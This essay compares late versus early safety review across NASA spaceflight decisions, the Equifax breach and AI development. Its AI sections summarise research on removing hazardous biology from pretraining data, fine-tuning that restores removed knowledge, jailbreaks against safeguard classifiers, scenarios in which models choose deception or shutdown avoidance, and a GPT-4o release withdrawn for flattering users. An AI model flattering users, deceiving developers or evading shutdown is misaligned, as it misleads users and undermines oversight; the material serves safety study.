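Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, led an independent review in 2024 that agreed with NASA about the cause. Hill also sat on the agency's outside safety panel, so he knew its work well but was not a complete outsider. Berger (2026) reports in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day in January 2026 going through the findings with outside experts and expressed "full confidence" in the shield.

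*Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* notes that the decision still drew objections. The most prominent critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat protection. He argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict how far it would spread, and he was still opposed after taking part in Isaacman's review. His objection was serious because NASA had not flown another empty Orion on the new path, so the first full test would have four people inside.

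The Artemis II crew splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. NASA later counted nine places where char had broken off the heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected.

A safe landing doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, since the shuttle had also landed safely with damaged O-rings. Better evidence is that Artemis II's heat shield suffered less damage, as NASA had predicted. In FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?*, NASA says that the shield's performance matched its ground tests. In 1985, by contrast, Thiokol's model put the most an O-ring could erode at 0.090 inches. One then eroded by 0.171 inches, but managers kept flying the shuttle. Mulloy told the commission that the model had assumed the first O-ring would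 seal. The Artemis engineers had a tested explanation for their fault, although one flight can't show how bad the cracking could get, which was Camarda's question.

### Starliner: bringing the capsule home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first flight with a crew. NASA and Boeing had launched it with a small helium leak that they considered manageable. More leaks appeared in orbit, and five of the thrusters that steer the capsule shut down as it approached the station. Four later worked again, but nobody fully understood why the thrusters had failed.

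Engineers spent the summer testing a similar thruster on the ground. They suspected that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but they couldn't predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home. Boeing maintained that Starliner was safe enough to carry the crew. Many people at NASA disagreed, and on 24 August the agency decided to bring the capsule back empty. Bill Nelson, NASA's administrator, referred to the two lost shuttles when he announced the decision. Starliner landed safely in September. The astronauts, who had expected to stay for about a week, came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

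This time the burden of proof was on Boeing rather than the doubters, and Boeing could not convince NASA that the thrusters would work. The decision also shows that a review after launch can still protect a crew if they have another way home.

NASA later investigated how Starliner had come to fly with a crew, and in February 2026 it classed the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware faults, inadequate testing and poor leadership. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's uncrewed flight in 2022, and NASA and Boeing went ahead with the crewed flight without finding the underlying cause. Isaacman considered the failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware faults.

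### Why operations changed more than designs

In these cases, independent review changed how NASA flew spacecraft more than how it built them. It helped keep two astronauts from returning on Starliner. On Artemis II it mostly confirmed a plan the programme's own engineers had worked out, and in 2006 it only recorded a disagreement. Damage in flight led to the redesign of the shuttle's joints, its foam and Orion's heat shield, and the technical authority did not yet exist when Challenger's joint needed redesigning.

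Public cases probably understate what the technical authorities do. If an engineer refuses a waiver during design and the programme changes a valve, there is no accident or press conference to bring the decision to public attention. Starliner's history suggests that problems aren't reliably caught this early, though Boeing designed that capsule under a commercial contract that gave NASA less control over the details than it has over Orion's.

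Reviewers also did better when the alternative was tolerable. Orion could take a steeper path, and Starliner's crew could wait for another capsule. Neither choice required NASA to cancel a mission or rebuild a spacecraft. The alternative in 1986 was even less disruptive, because Thiokol had first suggested a delay of only a few hours, but nobody told the officials who could have approved it.

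## Equifax: where the security team reports

Equifax, one of the three big American credit-reporting companies, had separated its security team from the department whose systems it protected, much as NASA separated its technical authorities from its programmes. But Equifax did so only because two executives could not get along. In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of 148 million people from Equifax through a flaw in its software. The security team had sent out a warning about the flaw two months before the theft began, early enough to fix it. The team didn't run the computers that needed fixing, and its warning never reached the people who did.

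### From a public warning to a theft

Equifax ran a website where people could dispute errors in their credit records. Its programmers had built the site with Apache Struts, a free toolkit for web applications. On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned that a flaw in Struts let attackers run their own commands on an affected server. A patch was already available.

The next day, Equifax's security staff emailed about 400 people and told those responsible to install the patch within 48 hours. *Data Protection* (2018), an account of the breach by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the recipient list was out of date, so the notice didn't reach the people who would have installed the patch. A week later, a scan for vulnerable software missed the dispute site. By then intruders had found the site and confirmed that they could run commands on it.

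The theft began on 13 May. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the three databases behind the dispute site into 48 others. They ran about 9,000 queries and took the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections, which looked like ordinary web traffic.

Equifax had equipment to decrypt and inspect such traffic, but it only worked with a valid digital certificate. Nobody had renewed the certificate for 19 months, so the equipment let the traffic through uninspected. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

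Staff finally installed a new certificate on 29 July and soon saw suspicious traffic. They took the site offline the next day, 11 weeks after the theft began. Equifax disclosed the breach to the public on 7 September. It first said 143 million people were affected, then later raised the count to 148 million, or 56% of American adults.

Equifax's own investigation, which GAO summarises, identified four main factors: failing to identify the vulnerable server, failing to detect the intruders, failing to separate the databases, and poor control over data. None of these is about whom the security chief reported to, but the House committee's investigators thought the company's management structure had contributed.

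### Independent of IT, and cut off from it

The committee's Republican staff spent 14 months on their report, reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former Equifax employees who had worked directly with its computer systems. They found that Susan Mauldin, the chief security officer, reported to the chief legal officer. David Webb, the chief information officer (CIO), ran the IT department and was responsible for the systems Mauldin had to protect.

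The arrangement was about ten years old. SANS's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack*, a commentary from a security training organisation, says that an earlier security chief had reported to an earlier CIO, but the two clashed so badly that the company moved security under the legal department. Both had left by the time Webb and Mauldin took over, but Equifax kept security there.

The House Oversight Committee concluded that unclear lines of authority had led to an "execution gap" between making IT policy and carrying it out. *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this an "accountability gap". Security staff could set a 48-hour deadline for a patch, but the people who had to install it worked for someone else. No manager below the chief executive was responsible for both setting the deadline and installing the patch. A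 dispute would have had to go from Mauldin to the chief legal officer, then to the chief executive, then down to Webb.

SANS goes too far in calling this split the "ultimate reason" for the breach. A security team inside IT can also have an old mailing list and a faulty scan, and the committee partly blamed the complex custom-built systems left over from Equifax's rapid growth. The certificates are better evidence against the structure. Hundreds lapsed, some for well over a year, and a manager in charge of both the monitoring and the machines would have had more reason to notice. But one case can't show how often the same structure works well elsewhere.

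Equifax hired a new security chief, Jamil Farshchi, in February 2018. In *Written Testimony of Mark Begor*, Begor (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that Farshchi reported directly to him as chief executive. This removed the lawyer from the reporting chain and put the security chief on the same level as the CIO. Security and IT had no shared manager below the chief executive, so the two departments still had to cooperate. Equifax also replaced its chief executive and its CIO after the breach, so it is hard to attribute any later improvement to the new reporting line.

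### The case for each line

Most large companies call the head of security the chief information security officer (CISO). The job grew out of IT. IANS Research's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) describes how a company typically starts with a few security specialists in IT operations, forms them into a group under an IT manager, and later promotes the head of that group to CISO, under the chief information officer (CIO). Only some companies later make the CISO the CIO's equal.

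Besides history, there are practical reasons to keep security under the CIO. The CISO then works alongside the people who run the servers, so it is easier to find out which ones use Struts, and one manager is responsible for both finding a flaw and fixing it. At Equifax this might have got the patch to the right people. But companies judge CIOs largely on delivering new systems and keeping the old ones running, and security work often interrupts both. TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* warns that the CIO can veto the CISO's actions and control their priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* gives the example of a CIO who wants to collect as much valuable data as possible and a CISO who wants less of it to protect. If they disagree, the CIO wins, and senior managers may never learn about the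 disagreement. NASA's shuttle managers did not hear about the O-ring concerns in 1986 for much the same reason.

Putting security under the legal or risk department is meant to prevent this. Banks divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence": the business units that take risks and control them day to day, a risk department that oversees those units, and internal auditors who check both. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote this division into its standards for large banks. Protiviti (2021), a consulting firm, says that banks then made their CISOs independent of the CIO by having them report to the chief risk officer, the chief audit executive, the finance chief or the chief executive. But EY notes that some financial institutions keep the CISO in the first line, under IT security, while others put the role in the second, under risk and compliance.

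A chief legal officer is also independent of IT and knows when the law requires a company to report a breach. The weakness of both reporting lines is that security staff outside IT depend on IT to tell them what is running, and their manager may be unable to judge the technical answer. They can write a policy and record that someone has broken it, but they can't easily tell whether a patch is installed on a particular server. The safety coordinators on British building projects had a similar problem.

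The third option is for the CISO to report to the chief executive. *Improving Information Security Through Organizational Change*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, argues that security teams inside IT struggle to get projects and staff approved, so the CISO must report at the highest level to be heard. This CISO can raise a problem without the CIO's permission and can hear about plans, such as an acquisition, before they are final. However, a chief executive has little time for each subordinate and may not be able to tell a serious warning from a routine one. Interest in security also tends to be greatest just after a breach. And the CISO is still outside IT, so the problem of distance remains unless the chief executive makes the two departments work together.

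Some companies say their CISO reports to the board of directors. This usually means the CISO briefs the board periodically, while someone else sets the CISO's pay and priorities. A board that meets a few times a year can't supervise a manager's daily work, but regular briefings give the CISO a way around an unhelpful boss.

### How common each line is

Security teams still most often report to the CIO. In 2017 ISACA found that 63% of CISOs worldwide reported through the CIO and 21% to the chief executive or the board, according to *Reviewing National Cybersecurity Awareness for Users and Executives in Africa* (2019).

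A more recent count comes from the annual reports of American public companies, which now have to describe how they manage cybersecurity. Material Incidents' *CISO Reporting Structure*, a newsletter analysis, started from about 3,500 of these reports. In 830 of them, a CISO led the security programme, and 432 of those named the CISO's boss. Nearly 40% of the bosses were CIOs. Chief executives, chief risk officers and chief technology officers together made up another 31%. The author excluded statements that the CISO reported to the board, reasoning that they probably described briefings.

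The fall from 63% to under 40% may be partly real, but the two sources cover different companies. The American figure also leaves out the 398 companies that had a CISO but didn't name the CISO's boss. A company may be more willing to name a chief executive than a middle manager in IT.

Chief risk officers were the third most common bosses of CISOs in the American data, but they rarely supervised CISOs outside finance. So a study that compares CISOs under risk officers with CISOs under CIOs is largely comparing banks with other companies.

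### Studies of reporting lines and security

*Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014), in the trade magazine *CSO*, reports a survey of more than 9,000 people worldwide that the magazine ran with its sister publication *CIO* and the accounting firm PwC. Organisations where the CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents than those where the CISO reported to the chief executive, and their financial losses were 46% higher.

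These differences are large, but the respondents supplied the figures themselves, and the comparison doesn't adjust for company size or industry. A few very expensive incidents can also skew an average loss. The article was a reply to John Pescatore, a security analyst who had said there was "zero real-world correlation" between security and reporting to the CIO. The survey did find a correlation, but it can't show that changing whom the CISO reports to would reduce losses.

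Peer-reviewed research on where security teams report is scarce. *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) examined how well security staff got on with internal auditors. The relationship was better where the CISO reported independently of IT and where senior managers supported security. A better relationship had a positive effect on the number of control weaknesses and rule violations that companies reported, and on the number of security incidents they detected, both before and after material harm had occurred.

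This is the best evidence for moving security out of IT, but the effect is indirect and hard to interpret. An increase in detected incidents could mean that companies are catching more of the same number of attacks, or that more attacks are succeeding. Specialists also read the results differently. Gao's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (2023), cites the study as finding fewer control weaknesses, although "a positive effect on the number" more naturally means that companies reported more of them.

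Gao studied CISO reporting lines using quarterly data from 2016 to 2020 on companies in the S&P 1500 share index, and knew of no other study of the subject. The sample left out the IT industry and had 12,979 observations, each covering one company in one quarter. Gao counted how often executives used security-related words when presenting results to investors, and compared this with operating income in the next quarter.

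Among companies whose CISO reported to the head of IT, more talk of security was associated with lower income (coefficient −1.53). The coefficient was 1.79 higher where the CISO reported outside IT, enough to cancel the association. Gao suggests that a boss outside IT weighs the cost of security measures against the needs of the business and picks ones that disrupt work less.

The result is fragile. A CISO reported outside IT in only 1.8% of the observations, or about 230, and with a standard error of 0.90 the estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual test. The size of the effect Gao describes is also hard to believe. Gao reads the average association, before dividing companies by reporting line, as a 23.5% fall in operating income for each 1% increase in mentions of security. At that rate, a company that mentioned security 10% more often would lose nearly all its income.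 The published ranges suggest that both quantities are logarithms, in which case the fall is only about 0.2%. More importantly, Gao measured income, not breaches, so the study doesn't show which reporting line is safer.

A chief executive's knowledge of IT may matter as much as where the security team reports. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, published in *Information Systems Research*, examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise tended to have fewer. If the expertise caused the difference, reporting to the chief executive may help a CISO more when that executive understands IT.

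Executive pay may affect how soon companies disclose a breach. In another part of the dissertation, Gao found that public companies that had suffered breaches told investors sooner when their technology executives earned more, and later when their other executives earned more. When directors had cybersecurity experience, the link between technology executives' pay and earlier disclosure was weaker, and the link between other executives' pay and later disclosure was stronger. This is a little discouraging for anyone who expects an expert board to protect the CISO, though disclosure to investors is only a small part of a CISO's work.

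### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Companies reorganise after breaches. In 2018, Equifax's CISO reported to the chief executive, and the company had already suffered one of the largest data breaches in American history. A researcher who matched that year's organisation chart with the company's record of breaches would conclude that reporting to the chief executive was dangerous. Gao found that companies were also more likely to put a CISO in top management when others in their industry had done so or had suffered breaches. Companies also make different changes. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target hired a new CISO who reported to the CIO.

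Good security teams also find more breaches. If someone had surveyed Equifax in June 2017, the company would have reported no theft from the dispute site, because its monitoring equipment was not working. Replacing the certificate got the equipment working again, which improved the company's security and raised its number of recorded breaches by one.

Companies that choose different reporting lines differ in other ways too. ISTARI's *The Impact of CIO Characteristics on Data Breaches*, a summary of academic research, says that companies which publicly name a CIO are more likely to suffer a breach. This is probably because those companies tend to be larger and have more data to steal, rather than because naming a CIO attracts hackers. Similarly, a chief executive who takes security seriously may both promote the CISO and pay for better defences, and the defences could account for the lower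 losses.

The 2014 bank rules offer a possible way around this, since they applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Researchers could compare banks just above the threshold, which had to act, with those just below it. But few banks are near the threshold and serious breaches are rare, so the answer might still be uncertain. Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, are taking a broader approach. They use a language model to extract reporting lines from companies' annual reports and will compare them with how well the companies respond to incidents. They describe the existing evidence as limited.

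### Budget, access and the power to switch things off

The research doesn't support one reporting line for every company. It gives some reason to prefer a CISO outside IT, mainly because cooperation with auditors seems better. But Equifax's CISO was already outside IT in 2017, and the security team lacked the working contact with IT that would have made this independence useful. The team could challenge the IT department, but couldn't provide what bank regulators call "effective challenge".

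A security team's budget, access to systems and authority to stop work may matter more than whom it reports to, and a company can grant all three under any of the reporting designs. A CISO who reports to the chief executive but has to ask the CIO for staff and money has gained little independence. Tracking hundreds of certificates is dull and brings in no revenue, so a CIO can easily postpone it unless the security team can pay for it.

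Equifax's security staff might have caught the flaw in March if they'd had a complete list of the company's servers, the software on each and the person responsible for it, along with permission to check the servers directly. Instead, they had to rely on an old mailing list. A CISO inside IT can often get this information and access through colleagues, but one outside IT needs a formal right to them.

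With stop authority, the security team could have taken the dispute site offline until someone patched it. That would have been inconvenient, but people could have sent in their disputes by post or telephone for a few days. The authority alone would probably not have helped, because the scan had found nothing and the team had no reason to think the site was vulnerable. The team would also have needed a rule that any server goes offline after 48 hours unless its owner confirms that it is safe. The dispute site's owners never got the email, so nobody would have confirmed that it was safe, and it would have gone offline two months before the theft.

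Such a rule would also shut down some servers that were safe, and the CIO would complain each time. A CISO who reports to that CIO would find it hard to keep the rule in place, which is probably the best argument for a separate reporting line.

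## Filtering training data: which model properties late safety work can reach

Equifax could have fixed the vulnerability in its dispute site at any time by installing a patch. An AI developer who finds a problem after pretraining may have no equivalent fix, because some properties of a model are much harder to change than others. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, but the model retains what it learned about viruses in pretraining, and further training can bring that knowledge out again. If the model is open-weight, anyone can do that training. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start, and have tested whether a model's behaviour also depends on its early training data.

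### Removing dangerous biology before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some on data that included documents on dangerous biology and some on data without them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Both figures are small by commercial standards.

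The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then judge the rest, so that harmless biology stayed in the training data. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

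For most of pretraining, the researchers removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier in only one version of the model, for the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut removals from 9.4% of documents to 5%. They replaced what they removed, so every model trained on the same amount of text.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version that never presented the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but slightly above models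 treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safety methods applied after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

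Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can do that can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A government could afford that, though an individual might not.

The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. They did well on biology questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, so filtering does little to restrict a model that can search the web. Circuit breaking helped here, which is a reason to use both methods, but no combination withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects it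 won't hold up as models improve.

A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by training one filtered model for everybody and giving vetted scientists access to a database of the material it filtered out.

### How well filtering works elsewhere

Anthropic got a smaller effect when it tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above chance. Other abilities did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise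 score well.

Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier best at sorting artificial examples did not help when they added it as a second filtering stage. The resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained without any filter. A reviewer who checks only the filter's accuracy could miss this failure.

There is some evidence that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could keep the rest of a useful page that contained a stray medical sentence. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could have matched the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents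 were filtered, the fraction was only about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size, though 1.8 billion parameters is far below the size of a leading commercial model.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical requests better than the unfiltered model did. This goes against the worry that filtering leaves a model knowing too little about a subject to recognise requests it should refuse.

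Medicine is fairly easy to separate from the rest of biology. Hacking is harder to separate because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists such entangled skills as an unsolved problem. It also asks whether a model could infer dangerous facts from harmless ones that the filter let through. If so, a developer would have to remove a much wider range of science, which would make the model less useful to honest researchers.

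Two newer methods act during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model at intervals to get worse at it. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with the company AE Studio on a method that stores knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate set of artificial neurons, which the developer can delete or keep. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version, which Anthropic says would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model. The researchers tested the method on models of up to five billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used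 it in any of its products.

All these methods require a decision before pretraining ends, and in most cases before it starts.

### When to introduce safety training

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents works, whereas a model can be rude or help with a crime without any specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

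Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and, in some versions, tags marking harmful text. They added this material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

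The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the models generated text and whether they were fine-tuned afterward. When they generated text ordinarily, the models that started on the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% worked best. When the models instead used the tags to discard risky continuations as they generated text, including the material from the beginning worked best.

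Models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own. Even so, the results from these small models give no reason to think that a review 20% of the way through pretraining would be too late to improve behaviour.

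### Teaching a model about well-behaved AI

A related idea is that models may behave badly partly because their training data contains many stories and articles about AI behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. For two models, about 1% of the data was extra artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and chooses well or badly. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

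| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios the extra documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect lasted through post-training. After post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model trained with added good examples chose it 9% of the time, when both had a prompt asking for good behaviour. According to an online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, later fine-tuning on harmless material weakened the effect of post-training, and models moved back towards their earlier rates.

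There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Before post-training, the ordinary model scored close to the 50% that guessing between two options would give. The good examples may have partly taught the model which kind of answer is the "aligned" one. Each run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the researchers could not repeat runs to see how much results vary by chance. After post-training, the model with extra bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, which the theory doesn't predict.

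The most useful result for reviewers is that a developer could get most of the benefit by adding the good examples late. After post-training, a model that had them throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that got them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The developer would not have to repeat the 550 billion tokens that came before.

### Attempts to extend the result

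OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tried the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between the main part of pretraining and post-training. OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of the model on the good examples and another on the bad ones, left a third unchanged, and then used reinforcement learning to train all three in reasoning. On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller.

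On more realistic tests the effect mostly disappeared. The copy trained with good examples and the copy trained with bad ones scored similarly on five of seven chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI therefore failed to extend the result to the kind of model that companies sell. But it used only 340 million tokens and added them late, so using more tokens or adding them earlier might work better.

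*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily later training can override what a model learned in midtraining. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

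The two versions of the model looked much the same in conversation, and both still endorsed the charter. A late reviewer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Early data can still affect how far a later fault spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* looked at models that were fine-tuned to misbehave on one narrow task. <br>

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, on hard tasks in an artificial dataset, the misbehaviour spread to other subjects about 7% of the time when a third of the pretraining examples were bad, and 15% of the time when all of them were. On the easiest task, the share of bad examples made little difference.

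The evidence that filtering training data can keep knowledge out of a model is stronger than the evidence that early data can shape its character. Later training has a large effect on behaviour, so it can help a late reviewer correct a model, but someone else can undo the correction by training the model further.

### The case for filters outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that do this for conversations about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. When it learns of a new danger, it can change the rules and retrain the classifiers, which could plausibly take days, while the main model stays in service. A data filter, by contrast, can only remove what someone thought of before pretraining.

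Filters outside the model also leave its useful knowledge intact. A vaccine researcher can still get help with virology, and the company can loosen the filter for customers it has vetted.

These classifiers have quickly improved in tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But it raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The second version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. These are Anthropic's tests of its own product, and they cover a narrow set of subjects.

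Government testers have had more success against safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that could defeat even the best-defended systems.

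These figures are hard to compare with those for data filtering, because researchers measure outside filters by the hours an expert needs to get past them, and data filters by the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge. An outside filter also works only against a customer who uses the company's servers, not against someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights. A data filter offers some protection in both cases, though much less if the model can look up the missing information.

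### What developers report

Developers report filtering their pretraining data, but usually without saying how much they removed or how well it worked. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce risks. OpenAI was more specific about its 2025 open-weight model. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company said it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

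The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text of a new language model, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Developers of biology models have filtered more precisely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

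*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* criticizes model cards for often omitting how much data was filtered and how much computing the filtering used. Without those figures, an outside reviewer can't tell whether the filtering was thorough or superficial.

### Reviewing the data before pretraining

A reviewer who arrives after pretraining can still ask for many safety measures, including refusal training, circuit breaking, a filter outside the model, and a short extra round of training on good examples. Checks during reinforcement learning are early enough for all of these. But if the model knows too much about a dangerous subject, the most durable remedy is to change the data and pretrain again, which repeats the most expensive step.

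Filtering training data matters more if the company will publish the model's weights, because the safeguards then have to be in the model itself, and those added after pretraining are easy to remove. If the company won't publish the weights, a good filter outside the model may be enough, and the company can improve it later. The company should therefore decide whether to publish before it chooses the training data, or the reviewers should at least know by then whether it plans to.

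An early review of the data need not take long, since filtering takes little compute compared with training. Reviewers could look at samples of what the filter removed and kept, then test a small model trained on the filtered data. They should also check whether the filter removed useful or politically sensitive material. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress historical events or viewpoints, and users of the finished model would have trouble noticing the gap.

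When reviewers are unsure whether a subject is dangerous enough to remove, Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct suggests leaving it out, at least when it is narrow and few users need it. The developer can later train the model on the missing text or supply it through a database, but may have to restart training if too little was removed.

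## GPT-4o: short testing and a release that was reversed

Post-training largely determines how a chatbot treats its users, so a review just before release should be early enough to correct that. OpenAI had that chance in April 2025, when some of its expert testers thought a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved slightly oddly. The company released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Separately, employees had already complained that OpenAI gave its testers too little time.

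### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how to check a model for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. According to a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and the testers had to fit the framework's evaluations into one week. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said.

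OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". The team had done dry runs and had evaluators waiting in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea, because a bad result could then have changed the product without cancelling the launch. But the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leaders on test results, that it would have little time to study them.

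Some testing fell outside the one-week figure. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o system card*, more than 100 outside testers tried various snapshots of the model between early March and late June 2024. Some of their work came too late to affect the May launch, though OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

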